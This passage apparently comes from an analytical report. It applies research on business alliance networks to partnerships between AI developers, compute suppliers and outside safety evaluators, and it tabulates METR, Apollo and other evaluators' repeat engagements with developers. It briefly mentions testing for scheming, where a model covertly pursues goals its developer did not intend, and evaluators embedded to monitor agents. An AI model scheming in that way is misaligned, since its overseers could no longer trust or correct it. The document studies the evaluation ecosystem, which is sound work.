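Here *α*₀ is the cost of a tie, and "same type" is 1 if the firms are alike and 0 if not. The 2 is there because a new tie between A and B has two effects for each partner C they share. A and B now have C in common, and A and C now have B in common. The two firms form the tie if their combined gain, plus a random amount for how well they suit each other, is at least zero.

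Gaonkar and Mele chose this method because standard statistical models treat each pair's decision as independent, even though one tie can change the value of another. They estimated that firms favoured their partners' partners and firms similar to themselves in age, location and capital under management. The method does not require data on the order in which ties formed, but it assumes the network has settled into a long-run pattern. That assumption would be hard to defend for AI, where some of the largest contracts are only months old.

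### Central organisations and status

Positional embeddedness can bring firms together even when they share no partner. A central organisation hears about more opportunities and is known to more firms. Its many ties also suggest that it is willing and able to cooperate. One manager told Gulati and Gargiulo that other firms approached the manager's company about alliances much more often than it approached them. The researchers expected central organisations to prefer each other, because an obscure partner adds little to their standing, though an obscure firm with an important new technology might be an exception.

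In a new network, most organisations have too few ties to stand out, so they can't judge potential partners by their position. Gulati and Gargiulo found that as differences in position grew, two organisations' centrality had more effect on whether they formed an alliance, and their need for each other had less. If AI firms follow the same pattern, need should explain more of their early partnerships than of their later ones.

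The sociologist Joel Podolny's *A Status-Based Model of Market Competition* (1993) explains why a prominent position can sustain itself. A high-status producer can offer goods of a given quality at a lower cost than a low-status one, and may earn more from them. In Burt's summary of how this worked among investment banks, investors who could not judge an investment looked at the bank's standing among other banks, which let high-status banks borrow more cheaply. Status therefore attracts offers, but a high-status firm has a reason to turn some of them down, because taking on many new partners to gain market share may damage the reputation that gave it the advantage.

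The claim that firms attract ties because they have many ties is circular unless their standing is measured in some other way. *Network Positions and Propensities to Collaborate* (Stuart, 1998) uses patents to measure the positions of 150 semiconductor firms. A firm's prestige was its share of all the citations that the firms' patents received over five years. Its crowding was the extent to which other firms' patents built on the same earlier inventions. After controlling for size, age and the number of recent alliances, a firm with prestige one standard deviation higher formed alliances at 1.25 times the rate, and a firm with crowding one standard deviation higher did so at 1.22 times the rate.

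In Stuart's network, 15 of the 150 firms took part in almost half of the alliances. They formed slightly more than five a year each, while the other 135 averaged 0.71. Nine of the ten most prestigious firms were among those 15. An alliance between any given pair of firms was rare. In 1991, 97 of the 9,316 pairs formed one, or about 1%.

Prestigious firms formed many alliances with each other and many with less prestigious firms, but two firms of low prestige seldom worked together. Stuart attributes the mixed pairs to bargaining. When IBM agreed to use a processor from the smaller chip-maker AMD, AMD's shares rose 13%, but analysts suspected that AMD had given IBM unusually good terms. A new evaluator might likewise accept less testing time or tighter limits on publication to name a famous developer as a partner.

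However, Stuart's results may not carry over to AI partnerships. The study covers only agreements between chip producers to develop or exchange technology. It leaves out their deals with equipment makers, which compute contracts resemble. Safety tests are not much like either kind of agreement.

### Links between separate groups

If every firm followed referrals, each would end up in a group whose members had all heard the same news. Burt argues that the larger gains come from structural holes, the gaps between groups that pay little attention to each other. A person with contacts on both sides of a gap hears news from both groups early and can influence how they come together. Burt compares two people in a sample network, each with six strong ties and one weak tie. James's contacts all lead to one group, while Robert's lead to three. Almost half of the network's indirect connections run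 through Robert, compared with about a twentieth through James.

Much of Burt's evidence concerns individuals. Among 170 senior men at an electronics manufacturer, for instance, those whose contacts overlapped more tended to be promoted later (a correlation of −0.40). Burt also cites research on companies, including a finding that semiconductor firms were more likely to innovate if they formed alliances outside their own technical area.

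When someone profits from bridging a gap, others notice and build their own bridges. Burt expects the value of another bridge to drop steeply after the first few, and to disappear long before everyone has built one. The advantage can last if information goes out of date quickly, as it may well do in AI, because there is always something new to pass on.

An evaluator that tests competing developers' unreleased models occupies a gap of this kind, because the developers tell each other little about them. It can learn which tests work on one company's model and use them on another's. But Stuart points out that firms may avoid a partner with ties to their rivals, for fear that it will leak what it learns. An evaluator can therefore keep its position only if developers trust it not to exploit most of the information the position gives it.

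If firms mainly rely on shared partners, new ties will form within existing groups and the network will keep its shape. Burt's argument instead implies that firms mainly look for gaps, so new ties will connect those groups and change the network's shape. In *Social Capital, Structural Holes and the Formation of an Industry Network*, Walker, Kogut and Shan (1997) tested these predictions on biotechnology start-ups and found strong support for the view that new relationships reproduce the existing network.

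A start-up with no record has a special reason to look for partners who can vouch for it, so established companies may behave differently. Walker and colleagues also suggest that structural holes may matter more in networks of market transactions. If so, compute and testing partnerships could follow different rules. A developer that rents compute from several unconnected suppliers can play them off against each other, which is the advantage Burt describes. A developer hands over confidential material for testing, so it may care more there about who can vouch for the evaluator.

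### A network of four firms

*A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) gives a method for working out which networks can last when each firm acts in its own interest. In its connections model, a firm benefits from its partners and, to a lesser extent, from its partners' partners, but spends resources only on its own ties.

Suppose there are four firms. A direct tie is worth 0.5 to each side, and the value halves with every further step, so a partner's partner is worth 0.25 and a firm three steps away is worth 0.125. Each tie also reduces each side's payoff by 0.3. Two firms must both agree to form a tie, but either can end it. A network is therefore stable if no firm would gain by cutting one of its ties and no two firms without a tie would both accept one.

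In a star, one firm is the hub and the other three have ties only to it. The hub receives 3 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.6. Each outer firm receives 0.2 from its tie to the hub and 0.25 from each of the other two outer firms, for a total of 0.7. Two outer firms do not form a tie because it would cost each of them 0.3 and raise their value to each other by only 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5. The star is stable because no firm gains by dropping a tie either. The hub would lose 0.5 and save only 0.3, and an outer firm would lose 1.0 because it would no longer be connected to any other firm.

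| Shape | Payoff to each firm | Total | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0 | 0 | No, any two firms gain 0.2 each by forming a tie |
| Line | 0.575 at the ends, 0.65 in the middle | 2.45 | No, the two end firms gain 0.075 each by forming a tie |
| Star | 0.6 for the hub, 0.7 for the others | 2.7 | Yes |
| Ring | 0.65 | 2.6 | Yes |
| A tie between every pair | 0.6 | 2.4 | No, a firm gains 0.05 by cutting a tie |

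The star and the ring are the only stable networks, and the star has the highest total value of any possible network. Four firms that happen to form a ring will stay in it, although a star would be worth 0.1 more in total. A network's present shape can thus depend on which ties formed first, even if every firm chose sensibly at each step.

Unlike Burt's go-between, who does better than the others, Jackson and Wolinsky's hub does worse because it pays for three ties and cannot charge anyone for the connections it provides. If the cost of a tie rose to 0.6, the hub would lose 0.1 on each one and drop them all. No ties would form, although a star would still be worth 0.9 in total. If each outer firm paid the hub 0.15, however, every firm would come out ahead and the star would be stable again. Gaonkar and Mele allow for such payments by looking at the two sides' combined gain.

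The example suits information and reputation, which can pass along a chain of partners, but not computing capacity, because a developer gets no chips from its supplier's other customers. Jackson (2001), in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, points out that links in such models are either present or absent and do not vary in strength. A four-day test would therefore count the same as a permanent desk in the developer's offices.

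### The rise and fall of a small world

Partnerships in a real industry can form a small world, in which most of a firm's partners are also partners of each other, yet a short chain of ties connects almost any two firms. Researchers measure the ties among partners with clustering, which is the share of possible ties among a firm's partners that exist, averaged over all firms. They measure the chains with average path length, which is the number of steps on the shortest route between two firms, averaged over all pairs.

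Gulati, Sytch and Tatarynowicz (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Small Worlds*, mapped partnerships in the global computer industry every six months from 1996 to 2005. They divided the largest connected part of the network into groups, and called a tie local if it stayed within a group and bridging if it joined two. Local ties grew from 124 in 1996 to 2,429 in 2004, and bridging ties grew from 10 to 391. Clustering rose and paths between firms became shorter until about 2000. Then both trends reversed, because firms formed fewer new bridging ties and the old ones expired.

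According to Gulati and colleagues, firms built bridges between groups to reach unfamiliar knowledge, but as knowledge spread, the groups became more alike and each new bridge was less useful. The firms in the main network did become less diverse after 2000, both in their lines of business and in their patents. Newcomers increasingly formed partnerships elsewhere, and some groups broke away.

The obvious rival explanation is the collapse of the internet stock boom in 2000. Gulati and colleagues checked whether a shock had rearranged the industry by comparing firms' numbers of ties before and after that year. The correlation was about 0.84, so the leading firms mostly kept their positions. But a general slump could discourage new partnerships of every kind without changing which firms led. New local ties per firm also fell sharply after 2000, which fits a slump at least as well as it fits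 the explanation about bridges. Only about 1% of the agreements had a recorded end date, so the researchers assumed that each lasted five years, though assuming between three and seven gave the same pattern.

Firms may also form bridging ties to other groups because their partners do. In *Toward a Theory of Extended Contact*, Sytch, Tatarynowicz and Gulati (2011) argue that a firm whose partner finds new contacts in another group becomes relatively more dependent on that partner, and may look for distant contacts of its own. Emerson's example is of two playmates, one of whom feels neglected and finds a third. Sytch and colleagues also found in simulations that computer firms were far more inclined to form bridging ties than firms in cars, new materials or chemicals. Gulati and Gargiulo's evidence on shared partners comes partly from cars and new materials, so it may overstate how closely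 firms in a fast-moving industry keep to familiar circles.

### The AI sector as a network

In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Six firms can form only 15 pairs, so most of these deals must have involved other companies or been repeat deals between the same pairs. The count predates Anthropic's 2025 agreements with Microsoft and Nvidia and its 2026 contracts with SpaceX. It also cannot prove that the six firms are the sector's hubs, because the authority counted only deals involving at least one of them.

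Anthropic has compute or investment ties with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and SpaceX. A map drawn from published contracts may exaggerate how central Anthropic is, because its stock-market filing revealed contract details that private companies usually keep to themselves. A count of deals can also include the same relationship several times when a supplier invests in its customer.

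Staff moves give a more systematic picture. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to map how people in AI jobs moved between firms from 2010 to 2022. Its American network for 2022 contains 2,255 firms. The best-connected firm exchanged staff with 711 others, while most had few connections. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple were the most central. The hubs tended to connect with smaller firms that had few connections to each other, much like the outer firms in the four-firm star.

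AI hiring also became more concentrated. Across the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, the 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers accounted for 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Li and colleagues estimated an exponent for how a firm's later hiring scales with its past hiring. An exponent of 1 means that a firm with ten times the past hires attracts ten times the new ones. In the United States, the exponent was 1.046 for AI workers and 0.965 for other workers, so a firm with ten times the past hires would attract about 11 times as many new AI workers and about 9 times as many new workers of other kinds. The difference is small, but it can build up over many years. It may also reflect lasting differences in how attractive the firms are, rather than the effect of past hiring.

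A central position in AI hiring was valuable but less secure than one in other hiring. On average, 72.6% of the most central tenth of American firms in AI hiring were still in that tenth the following year, compared with 90.5% in other hiring.

These figures provide little direct evidence about partnerships. A researcher who leaves one company for another does not create a tie between them, since the first employer has agreed to nothing and may well object. The study identifies AI jobs by keywords, so its leading American firms include Walmart and General Motors, which are not frontier developers. Its data end in 2022, before any of the contracts and tests described so far.

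### Do testing ties follow compute ties?

The same companies appear in both testing and compute partnerships, though the two are usually treated as separate subjects. A cloud company that trains its own models might recommend its evaluator to a developer that rents computing capacity from it. The cloud company might also want outside tests of a developer's model before reselling that model. If either happens often, an evaluator's new partners should tend to be companies that already have compute partnerships with its earlier partners.

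No published study has tested whether two organizations in this field are more likely to work together when they share a partner, but METR's list of past partners allows a rough check. METR has worked with Anthropic, which gets compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which also train their own models. METR's list includes Amazon and Google DeepMind but not Microsoft or SpaceX, so the pattern holds for two of the four suppliers. The list also includes OpenAI, although it competes with Anthropic and does not supply it.

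Even the two matches are weak evidence. Amazon and Google train advanced models, which gives METR enough reason to want to test them, and a list of names does not show whether the compute tie or the testing tie came first. Accenture became an embedded evaluator after forming a commercial partnership with Anthropic itself, so the two companies needed no shared partner to introduce them.

A proper test would need the date of every first agreement between an evaluator and a developer. Five evaluators and eight developers would give only 40 pairs, and the largest developers would probably have the most compute and testing ties, whether or not one led to the other. Researchers could partly get around this by looking at what happened after a particular compute deal, such as Microsoft's agreement with Anthropic in November 2025. If compute ties lead to testing ties, evaluators that had already worked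 with Anthropic should have become more likely to start testing Microsoft's models after that date, compared with evaluators that had never worked with Anthropic.

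## How well do past alliances predict new ones in other industries?

Older industries have decades of records and many more pairs of firms than AI. Most studies of them find that two firms with a past alliance are more likely than other pairs to form a new one. But the size of the effect varies widely, and researchers who repeated one of the main studies with data from the next decade found no effect. Firms that suit each other may also keep forming alliances even if they learned nothing from the first, so past alliances may explain only part of the pattern.

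### Three industries in the 1980s

Gulati and Gargiulo followed materials, automation and automotive firms from 1981 to 1989. For each pair of firms in the same industry, they recorded whether the two formed an alliance in each year. They also counted the pair's alliances in the previous five years, since most alliances last no longer than that.

To estimate how much this history mattered, they used a probit model, which gives each pair a score and converts it into a probability:

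P(new alliance) = Φ(*a* + *b* × past alliances + other factors)

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −2.33 gives 1%. If *b* is positive, past alliances make a new one more likely. The other factors included how much the two firms differed in nationality and line of business, how similar their finances were, and how many alliances each had formed in total.

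The coefficient *b* was 1.38 when the model included no other measure of the pair's network ties. It fell to 0.73 when Gulati and Gargiulo added the number of partners the two firms shared, and to between 0.43 and 0.48 in the fullest versions, which also accounted for the firms' positions in the network. All these estimates were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce estimates so far from zero.

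The way Gulati and Gargiulo counted shared partners makes it hard to accept that these partners explain about half of the effect of history, as the drop from 1.38 to 0.73 seems to show. They set the count to zero for any pair that had already formed an alliance, to keep the two influences separate. No pair could then score above zero on both measures, so the measures should be negatively correlated, yet the study reports a correlation of +0.32. Perhaps they calculated that figure before setting the counts to zero.

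The published figures also make it hard to convert the coefficients into probabilities. Past alliances raised the chance of a new one, but the baseline chance is unclear. The three industries contain 4,543 possible pairs, so one record per pair per year over nine years should give 40,887 records, but the models use 7,266. The study also reports a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.09 for new alliances, but a yes-or-no variable with that mean has a standard deviation of 0.41.

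A firm's total number of recent alliances made no significant difference, so the result does not simply reflect some firms' tendency to form many alliances. In a further check, Gulati and Gargiulo found that the chance of a new alliance between two firms first rose with the number of past alliances between them and then fell.

### The chemical industry in two decades

Ahuja, Polidoro and Mitchell (2009), in *Structural Homophily or Social Asymmetry?*, studied 97 leading chemical companies in Western Europe, Japan and the United States that formed 338 alliances involving technology between 1983 and 1991. Each of the study's 37,124 records covers one pair of companies in one year, and about 1% of them contain a new alliance. Past alliances predicted new ones, with a coefficient of 0.44 for the number of past alliances and −0.03 for the square of that number, so each further alliance added slightly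 less to the prediction than the one before.

A pair with a 1% chance of a new alliance has a score of −2.33. With these coefficients, one past alliance adds 0.44 − 0.03 = 0.41, which raises the score to −1.92 and the chance to 2.8%.

Ghosh, Ranganathan and Rosenkopf (2016), in *The Impact of Context and Model Choice*, applied the same model to the chemical industry from 1991 to 2000. Their sample has 139 firms and 202 alliances, and a pair of firms had about a 0.7% chance of forming a new alliance in a given year. The coefficients were 0.74 for the number of past alliances and −1.23 for its square. One past alliance therefore lowers the model's score by 0.49 and reduces a 0.7% chance to about 0.16%.

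| Past alliances between the two firms | Yearly chance of a new one, 1983–1991 | Yearly chance of a new one, 1991–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.7% |
| One | 2.8% | 0.16% |
| Two | 5.9% | About 2 in a billion |

The last figure is absurd, which suggests that the model fits the later data badly. Only the squared term was statistically significant. Squaring gives great weight to pairs with many past alliances, and at least one pair had six, so a few unusual pairs may have determined the shape of the whole curve.

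Very few pairs in the later sample had allied before. Its 202 alliances and yearly rate of 0.7% imply roughly 29,000 records. The average number of past alliances per record was 0.017, so at most about 490 records can involve former partners. Those records would contain about three new alliances if past alliances had no effect, and about ten if they had the same effect as in the 1980s. The difference between the two decades may therefore depend on about seven alliances. The simple correlation between past and new alliances was 0.14 in the first study and zero in the second, which suggests that the effect disappeared in the 1990s but did not reverse.

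The two studies cover different kinds of alliances as well as different dates. Ahuja and colleagues counted only alliances with a technical component, while Ghosh and colleagues used a commercial database that covers all kinds. That database is sparse before 1990, but Ghosh and colleagues relied on its records from 1986 to 1990 to identify past partners. If some of those alliances are missing, they counted some past partners as new ones, which would make past alliances look less important than they were.

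Other factors predicted new alliances more consistently than past alliances did. In both decades, chemical companies were more likely to form an alliance if they sold similar products or operated in the same places.

Even in the 1980s, most pairs of firms with a past alliance did not form another in a given year, and many new alliances were between firms with no history together. The 128 pairs of joint-venture partners that Ahuja and colleagues describe had an average of 0.53 earlier alliances, compared with 0.07 for all pairs. Since a pair can't have a fraction of an alliance, at least 47% of these pairs had no earlier alliance.

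### History or fit?

Suppose an industry has 1,000 pairs of firms, and past alliances have no effect on new ones. In 100 of the pairs, the firms suit each other and form an alliance in 20% of years. The other 900 pairs form one in 1% of years. In the first year, 20 of the well-suited pairs and 9 of the others form an alliance.

In the second year, those 29 pairs form about 4.1 new alliances on average, a rate of 14%. The other 971 pairs form about 24.9, a rate of 2.6%. A researcher who cannot see which firms suit each other would conclude that a past alliance makes a new one more than five times as likely, although in this example past alliances have no effect on new ones.

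Statisticians call a real effect of past alliances on new ones "state dependence", and lasting hidden differences between pairs, such as how well they fit, "unobserved heterogeneity". With state dependence, trying a new evaluator once makes a developer more likely to use it again. If only fit matters, the trial gives outsiders information about the pair but doesn't change the chance of a repeat.

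Gulati and Gargiulo considered two statistical remedies, one of which was a fixed-effects model. This model estimates a separate constant for each pair of firms, which controls for differences between pairs that stay constant over time. But its estimates can be biased when the records cover a short period, and theirs covered only nine years.

They chose a random-effects model instead. It assumes that each pair's hidden suitability is normally distributed and unrelated to the factors they measured. That is doubtful when one of those factors is past alliances. In the example above, well-suited pairs make up 10% of all pairs but 69% of those with a past alliance. Both models also assume that fit stays the same over time. If two firms' plans happen to match for three years, they may form several alliances in that time, and neither model would correct for the temporary fit.

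The studies reached different conclusions about how large the hidden differences are. In Gulati and Gargiulo's fullest models, lasting differences between pairs account for 21% to 24% of the variation that the measured factors leave unexplained. Ahuja and colleagues ran a similar check on the chemical industry and found such differences unimportant.

#### Random-graph models

Like Gaonkar and Mele's model of venture capital firms, an exponential random-graph model allows one tie to affect another. It does so by treating the whole network as a single outcome. The researcher first chooses patterns that might have shaped the network, such as triangles of three firms all allied with each other. A computer then generates many networks and adjusts the weight of each pattern until the real network looks typical of the generated ones.

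Ghosh and colleagues applied a random-graph model to the chemical industry of the 1990s. One past alliance multiplied the odds of a new one (the chance that it forms divided by the chance that it does not) by about 1.6. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to a tripling of the odds. The negative effect of alliance history therefore appears only in the probit model. The random-graph model also left out the squared term, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

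Shared partners predicted alliances better in this model than in the ordinary regression, where their effect was not significant. The first shared partner multiplied the odds of an alliance by about 1.4, and each additional one raised the odds by less.

Random-graph models can separate the effect of two firms' past alliances from the effects of shared partners and measured similarities, but not from the effect of unmeasured fit. Ghosh and colleagues entered past alliances as a characteristic of each pair, so if two firms suit each other in a way that no database records, the estimated effect of their past alliances may partly reflect that fit.

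#### Agent-based models

In an agent-based model, the researcher writes rules for imaginary firms and lets them form partnerships over many simulated years. Firms might prefer past partners in one version and choose whichever partner suits them best in another. The researcher then checks which version produces a network more like the real one.

A match on the number of repeated alliances would prove little, because either rule could produce the same total. The timing of those alliances is better evidence. If only fit matters, a well-suited pair in the example above waits an average of five years for its first alliance and another five for its second. The second wait should be shorter if history matters too. Even then, a good match shows only that a rule could have produced the real network, and another rule might fit equally well.

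A more direct test is whether firms restore a link that ends by chance, as they should if lasting fit brought them together. The American companies that lost a shared director through death or retirement rarely did so, which suggests that those links owed little to lasting fit. The same test could be applied to alliances, because a merger or a new law sometimes ends one for reasons that have little to do with how well the partners suit each other.

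### Does history matter most in young industries?

Ghosh and colleagues think past alliances predict new ones mainly in less mature industries. The chemical industry went through 2,866 mergers, divestitures and asset sales in the 1990s, up from 931 in the previous decade. Companies expanding abroad may have needed local partners they had never worked with. Some companies may have bought their old partners, making another alliance impossible. Firms may also have known their past partners' performance so well that an earlier alliance alone was no longer a good predictor of whether they would want another.

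To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues applied their random-graph model to 321 semiconductor alliances from the same decade. One past alliance doubled the odds of a new one, a statistically significant result. Semiconductor companies were not new in the 1990s, but the researchers call an industry "less mature" when its technology changes quickly and it is not dominated by a few large firms.

The evidence for a difference between the industries is weak. The coefficients were 0.69 for semiconductors and 0.47 for chemicals, a gap of 0.22 with a standard error of about 0.43. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, even though only one of the coefficients is significant. Gulati and Gargiulo had also given a reason to expect no difference, which is that two former partners know their own experience directly and can use it however old the surrounding network is.

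Ghosh and colleagues' explanation does not clearly predict how readily AI firms will return to past partners, because AI resembles both semiconductors and chemicals. If they are right, AI's rapid change, which is like that of semiconductors, should make its firms return to past partners more readily than chemical companies did in the 1990s, and this tendency should fade as the technology settles down. But AI also has a few very large developers and suppliers, which makes it more like chemicals.

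The figures from the chemical industry would not apply directly to AI. Chemical companies had thousands of possible pairings, so any one alliance was unlikely. AI has far fewer, and a given evaluator and developer might have a 50% chance of working together in a year. The coefficients from the 1980s would raise that chance to 66%, a much smaller proportional increase than the rise from 1% to 2.8%. To reliably detect an increase from 50% to 66%, researchers would need about 150 pairs with a shared history and another 150 without one.

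### Contracts and performance

Gulati found that repeated alliances in several industries between 1970 and 1989 less often involved shared ownership, such as a joint venture. Shared ownership gives each partner some control over what the other does, so firms that trust each other should need it less. Alliances that included joint research and development were more likely to involve shared ownership.

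The lower rate among repeated alliances fits the trust explanation, but it could have other causes. Two firms that already own a joint venture may run their next project through it instead of forming another. Later projects may also be smaller or simpler than the first. Other researchers disagree about whether trust replaces formal contracts or accompanies them, and some have found no relationship between the two.

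Gulati and Maxim Sytch later studied the suppliers of two large American car-makers and found that trust did not simply rise with the length of a relationship. The relationships included an ambivalent period early on. In the simple learning example with Tarnside and Kestrow, by contrast, the first good dealing raised a partner's score more than any later one. If the car-makers' experience is typical, a second contract may be little evidence of whether two firms trust each other.

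The terms of one alliance can affect a firm's chances of forming another. Ahuja and colleagues found that when a well-connected company formed a joint venture with a poorly connected one, the well-connected company was more likely to hold the majority of the shares. Poorly connected companies that had accepted more minority stakes were then less likely to form alliances with better-connected partners. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that outsiders may see a minority stake as a sign of weakness, or fear that the majority owner will control what the poorly connected company does next. The evidence is tentative because the estimate is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. Still, a new evaluator that accepts poor terms in order to name a famous developer as a partner could hurt its chances of later partnerships.

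In *Alliance networks and firm performance*, Goerzen (2007) studied a large sample of multinational corporations and found that those more inclined to repeat partnerships with shared ownership performed worse economically, possibly because they missed better partners elsewhere. But struggling companies may also return to old partners because no one else will work with them.

Research on investment banks gives some reason to doubt that second possibility. *Dancing with strangers* (Baum, Rowley and colleagues, 2005) relates banks' choice of partners to the gap between their performance and their aspirations. A bank far from its target may be more willing to risk partnering with a relative stranger. If struggling multinationals behave the same way, poor performance would lead to fewer repeated partnerships, and Goerzen's result would be harder to explain by reverse causation.

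### Why partnerships last or end

Two partners may keep working together for different reasons than they started. *Ties That Last* (Dahlander and McFarland, 2013) examined this difference among academics rather than firms, using records of 3,052 academics at Stanford University from 1993 to 2007. It looked first at which colleagues newly hired academics published with, then at which of these pairs published together again. The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of each outcome, after allowing for lasting differences between individuals.

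| Factor | Odds of a first joint publication | Odds of another |
|---|---|---|
| Same department | × 9.6 | × 1.7 |
| Same field of training | × 1.8 | × 0.4 |
| A shared collaborator | × 2.8 | No clear effect |
| Each further kind of joint work, such as a grant application | Does not apply | × 2.5 |
| More citations of their joint work | Does not apply | No clear effect |

Dahlander and McFarland found that shared collaborators helped people begin working together but had no clear effect on whether they continued. If the same is true of organisations, a recommendation might help an evaluator win its first contract with a developer but not its second. However, about 89% of the existing pairs had a shared collaborator, which left few pairs without one for comparison.

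Pairs that worked together in several ways were more likely to continue. This could mean that each kind of work strengthened the relationship, but people who get on well may also choose to do more things together. Dahlander and McFarland's models account for some people being better collaborators than others, but not for two particular people suiting each other unusually well, so they only partly separate the effect of shared history from the effect of fit.

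The most surprising result is that highly cited pairs were not more likely to publish together again, which they should have been if people returned to colleagues because their earlier work had succeeded. One explanation is habit, which researchers also call inertia. Li and Rowley (2002), in *Inertia and evaluation mechanisms in interorganizational partner selection*, proposed inertia as an alternative to the usual view that firms return to partners whose abilities and reliability they know. They tested both ideas on the groups that American investment banks form to sell new securities.

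The Stanford result has another possible explanation besides inertia. Dahlander and McFarland point out that a successful paper also brings its authors invitations from other people. These offers may draw coauthors away from each other while their success gives them a reason to keep working together, and the two effects could cancel out. The same could happen to a developer and an evaluator if a well-received report brought the evaluator offers from the developer's rivals.

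Dahlander and McFarland review earlier research on firms and their clients, which found that relationships tended to end when clients' needs changed and they found alternatives. This fits resource dependence better than trust, because clients left when they no longer needed what the firm controlled. The research also found that strong established relationships could outlast such changes, partly because clients adjusted their needs to what the firm could provide.

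A relationship can also end because one side has changed internally. Chen, Morrison and colleagues (2018) found that investment banks were more likely to lose established relationships as they became more complex. They argue that complexity weakens a bank's control over individual bankers, whose interests may differ from its own, and that the bank's informal promises depend on this control. A fast-growing AI developer could have the same problem if the managers who promised an evaluator good access no longer supervise the engineers who must provide it.

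## Which evaluators have tested the same AI developer more than once?

Databases record alliances in older industries, but none covers AI testing. Developers and evaluators do describe many of their tests in blog posts and in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Two evaluators also keep dated lists. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on AI models from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. METR wrote the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without any company's involvement, so they are not ties. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists 12 release tests for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta.

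### The published record

The table combines these lists with company posts and press reports. An engagement is one evaluator's work for one developer on one release, report or exercise. A METR report on both OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts as two engagements, one for each company. METR's reviews of two sections of the same Anthropic report count as one. Most dates are publication dates.

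| Evaluator | Developer | Date | Model or subject | Depth of access | Engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI | March 2023 | GPT-4 | Informal pilot on an early version | 1 |
| METR | OpenAI | August 2024 to April 2025 | GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini | Model access, including early checkpoints of o3 | 5 |
| METR | OpenAI | 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Early checkpoints and some internal results; for gpt-oss, OpenAI's methods | 3 |
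| METR | OpenAI | February to June 2026 | Internal models, GPT-5.6 Sol | Models' raw reasoning and answers about internal practices | 2 |
| METR | OpenAI | July to August 2026 | Agent monitoring, the Hugging Face incident | Work in OpenAI's offices | 2 |
| METR | OpenAI | November 2026 | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Embedded, limited to that run | 1 |
| METR | Anthropic | March 2023 | Claude | Informal pilot | 1 |
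| METR | Anthropic | October 2024 to April 2025 | Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 | Model access | 3 |
| METR | Anthropic | October 2025 to May 2026 | Three reviews of risk reports | Non-public documents and answers | 3 |
| METR | Anthropic | February to March 2026 | Internal models, agent monitoring | Models' raw reasoning; three weeks with internal systems | 2 |
| METR | Anthropic | September to November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, the August risk report | Model access before release | 2 |
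| METR | Anthropic | October 2026 | Risks, incidents and practices | Embedded, close to an employee's access | 1 |
| METR | Google and Meta | February to March 2026 | Internal models | Models' raw reasoning and non-public information | 1 each |
| Apollo | OpenAI | Undated, early | Fine-tuning service | Tests before launch | 1 |
| Apollo | OpenAI | August 2024 to July 2026 | 12 releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol | Model access, often to near-final checkpoints | 12 |
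| Apollo | OpenAI | September 2025 | Training against scheming | Joint research | 1 |
| Apollo | OpenAI | November 2026 | Training and internal use of models | Embedded for four months | 1 |
| Apollo | Anthropic | May 2025 to February 2026 | Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 | Checkpoints | 3 |
| Apollo | Meta | May 2026 | Muse Spark | Model access | 1 |
| SecureBio | OpenAI | 2025 and 2026 | GPT-5, Astra | GPT-5 with and without safeguards; four business days with Astra | 2 |
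| SecureBio | Anthropic | 2026 | Chemical and biological chapters of two risk reports | Lowest of three access tiers | 2 |
| US institute | Anthropic | November 2024 | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model access before release | 1 |
| US institute | OpenAI | December 2024 to July 2025 | o1, o3, ChatGPT Agent | Model access before release; early access to ChatGPT Agent | 3 |
| UK institute | Anthropic | 2024 | Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model access before release | 2 |
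| UK institute | OpenAI | December 2024 to April 2025 | o1, o3 | Model access before release | 2 |
| Transluce | OpenAI | November 2026 | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Embedded for six weeks | 1 |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | November 2026 | Models' internal workings during training | Embedded | 1 |

The 15 developer-evaluator pairs had 61 engagements in total. In 46 of these (75%), the developer had already used that evaluator. The other 15 were each pair's first engagement. Three pairs account for 38 of the 46 repeats: Apollo with OpenAI, METR with OpenAI, and METR with Anthropic.

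The stricter rule counts a case as a repeat only if both sides made a new decision. This gives a lower and less certain number, because a series of release tests might rest on one unpublished agreement. In 14 of the 46 cases, the partners clearly agreed to something new, such as a different subject, a separate timetable or a stay in the developer's offices. Only the US institute's work on o3 was clearly done under an existing agreement, its 2024 agreement with OpenAI. The other 31 cases are unclear, so the number of repeats under this rule is between 14 and 45.

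Even 46 repeats would not prove that developers prefer evaluators they know. OpenAI's 38 engagements involved all seven evaluators in the table, so 31 were repeats. Choosing one of the seven at random each time would almost certainly have given the same number, because 38 choices are enough to include all seven. The division of work is better evidence of a preference. METR and Apollo did 29 of the 38 engagements, while random choice would have given them about 11. This may be because OpenAI trusts them, but they also specialise in risks that few others can test for. Several evaluators often test the same model, so an extra engagement for Apollo does not mean that SecureBio lost one.

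### From informal pilots to government tests

Evaluators had limited access in the earliest tests. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested a version of GPT-4 in early 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's conclusion that a reliable judgement would also require access to the final version of the model and the chance to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further. METR described this work and its early tests of Claude as informal pilots.

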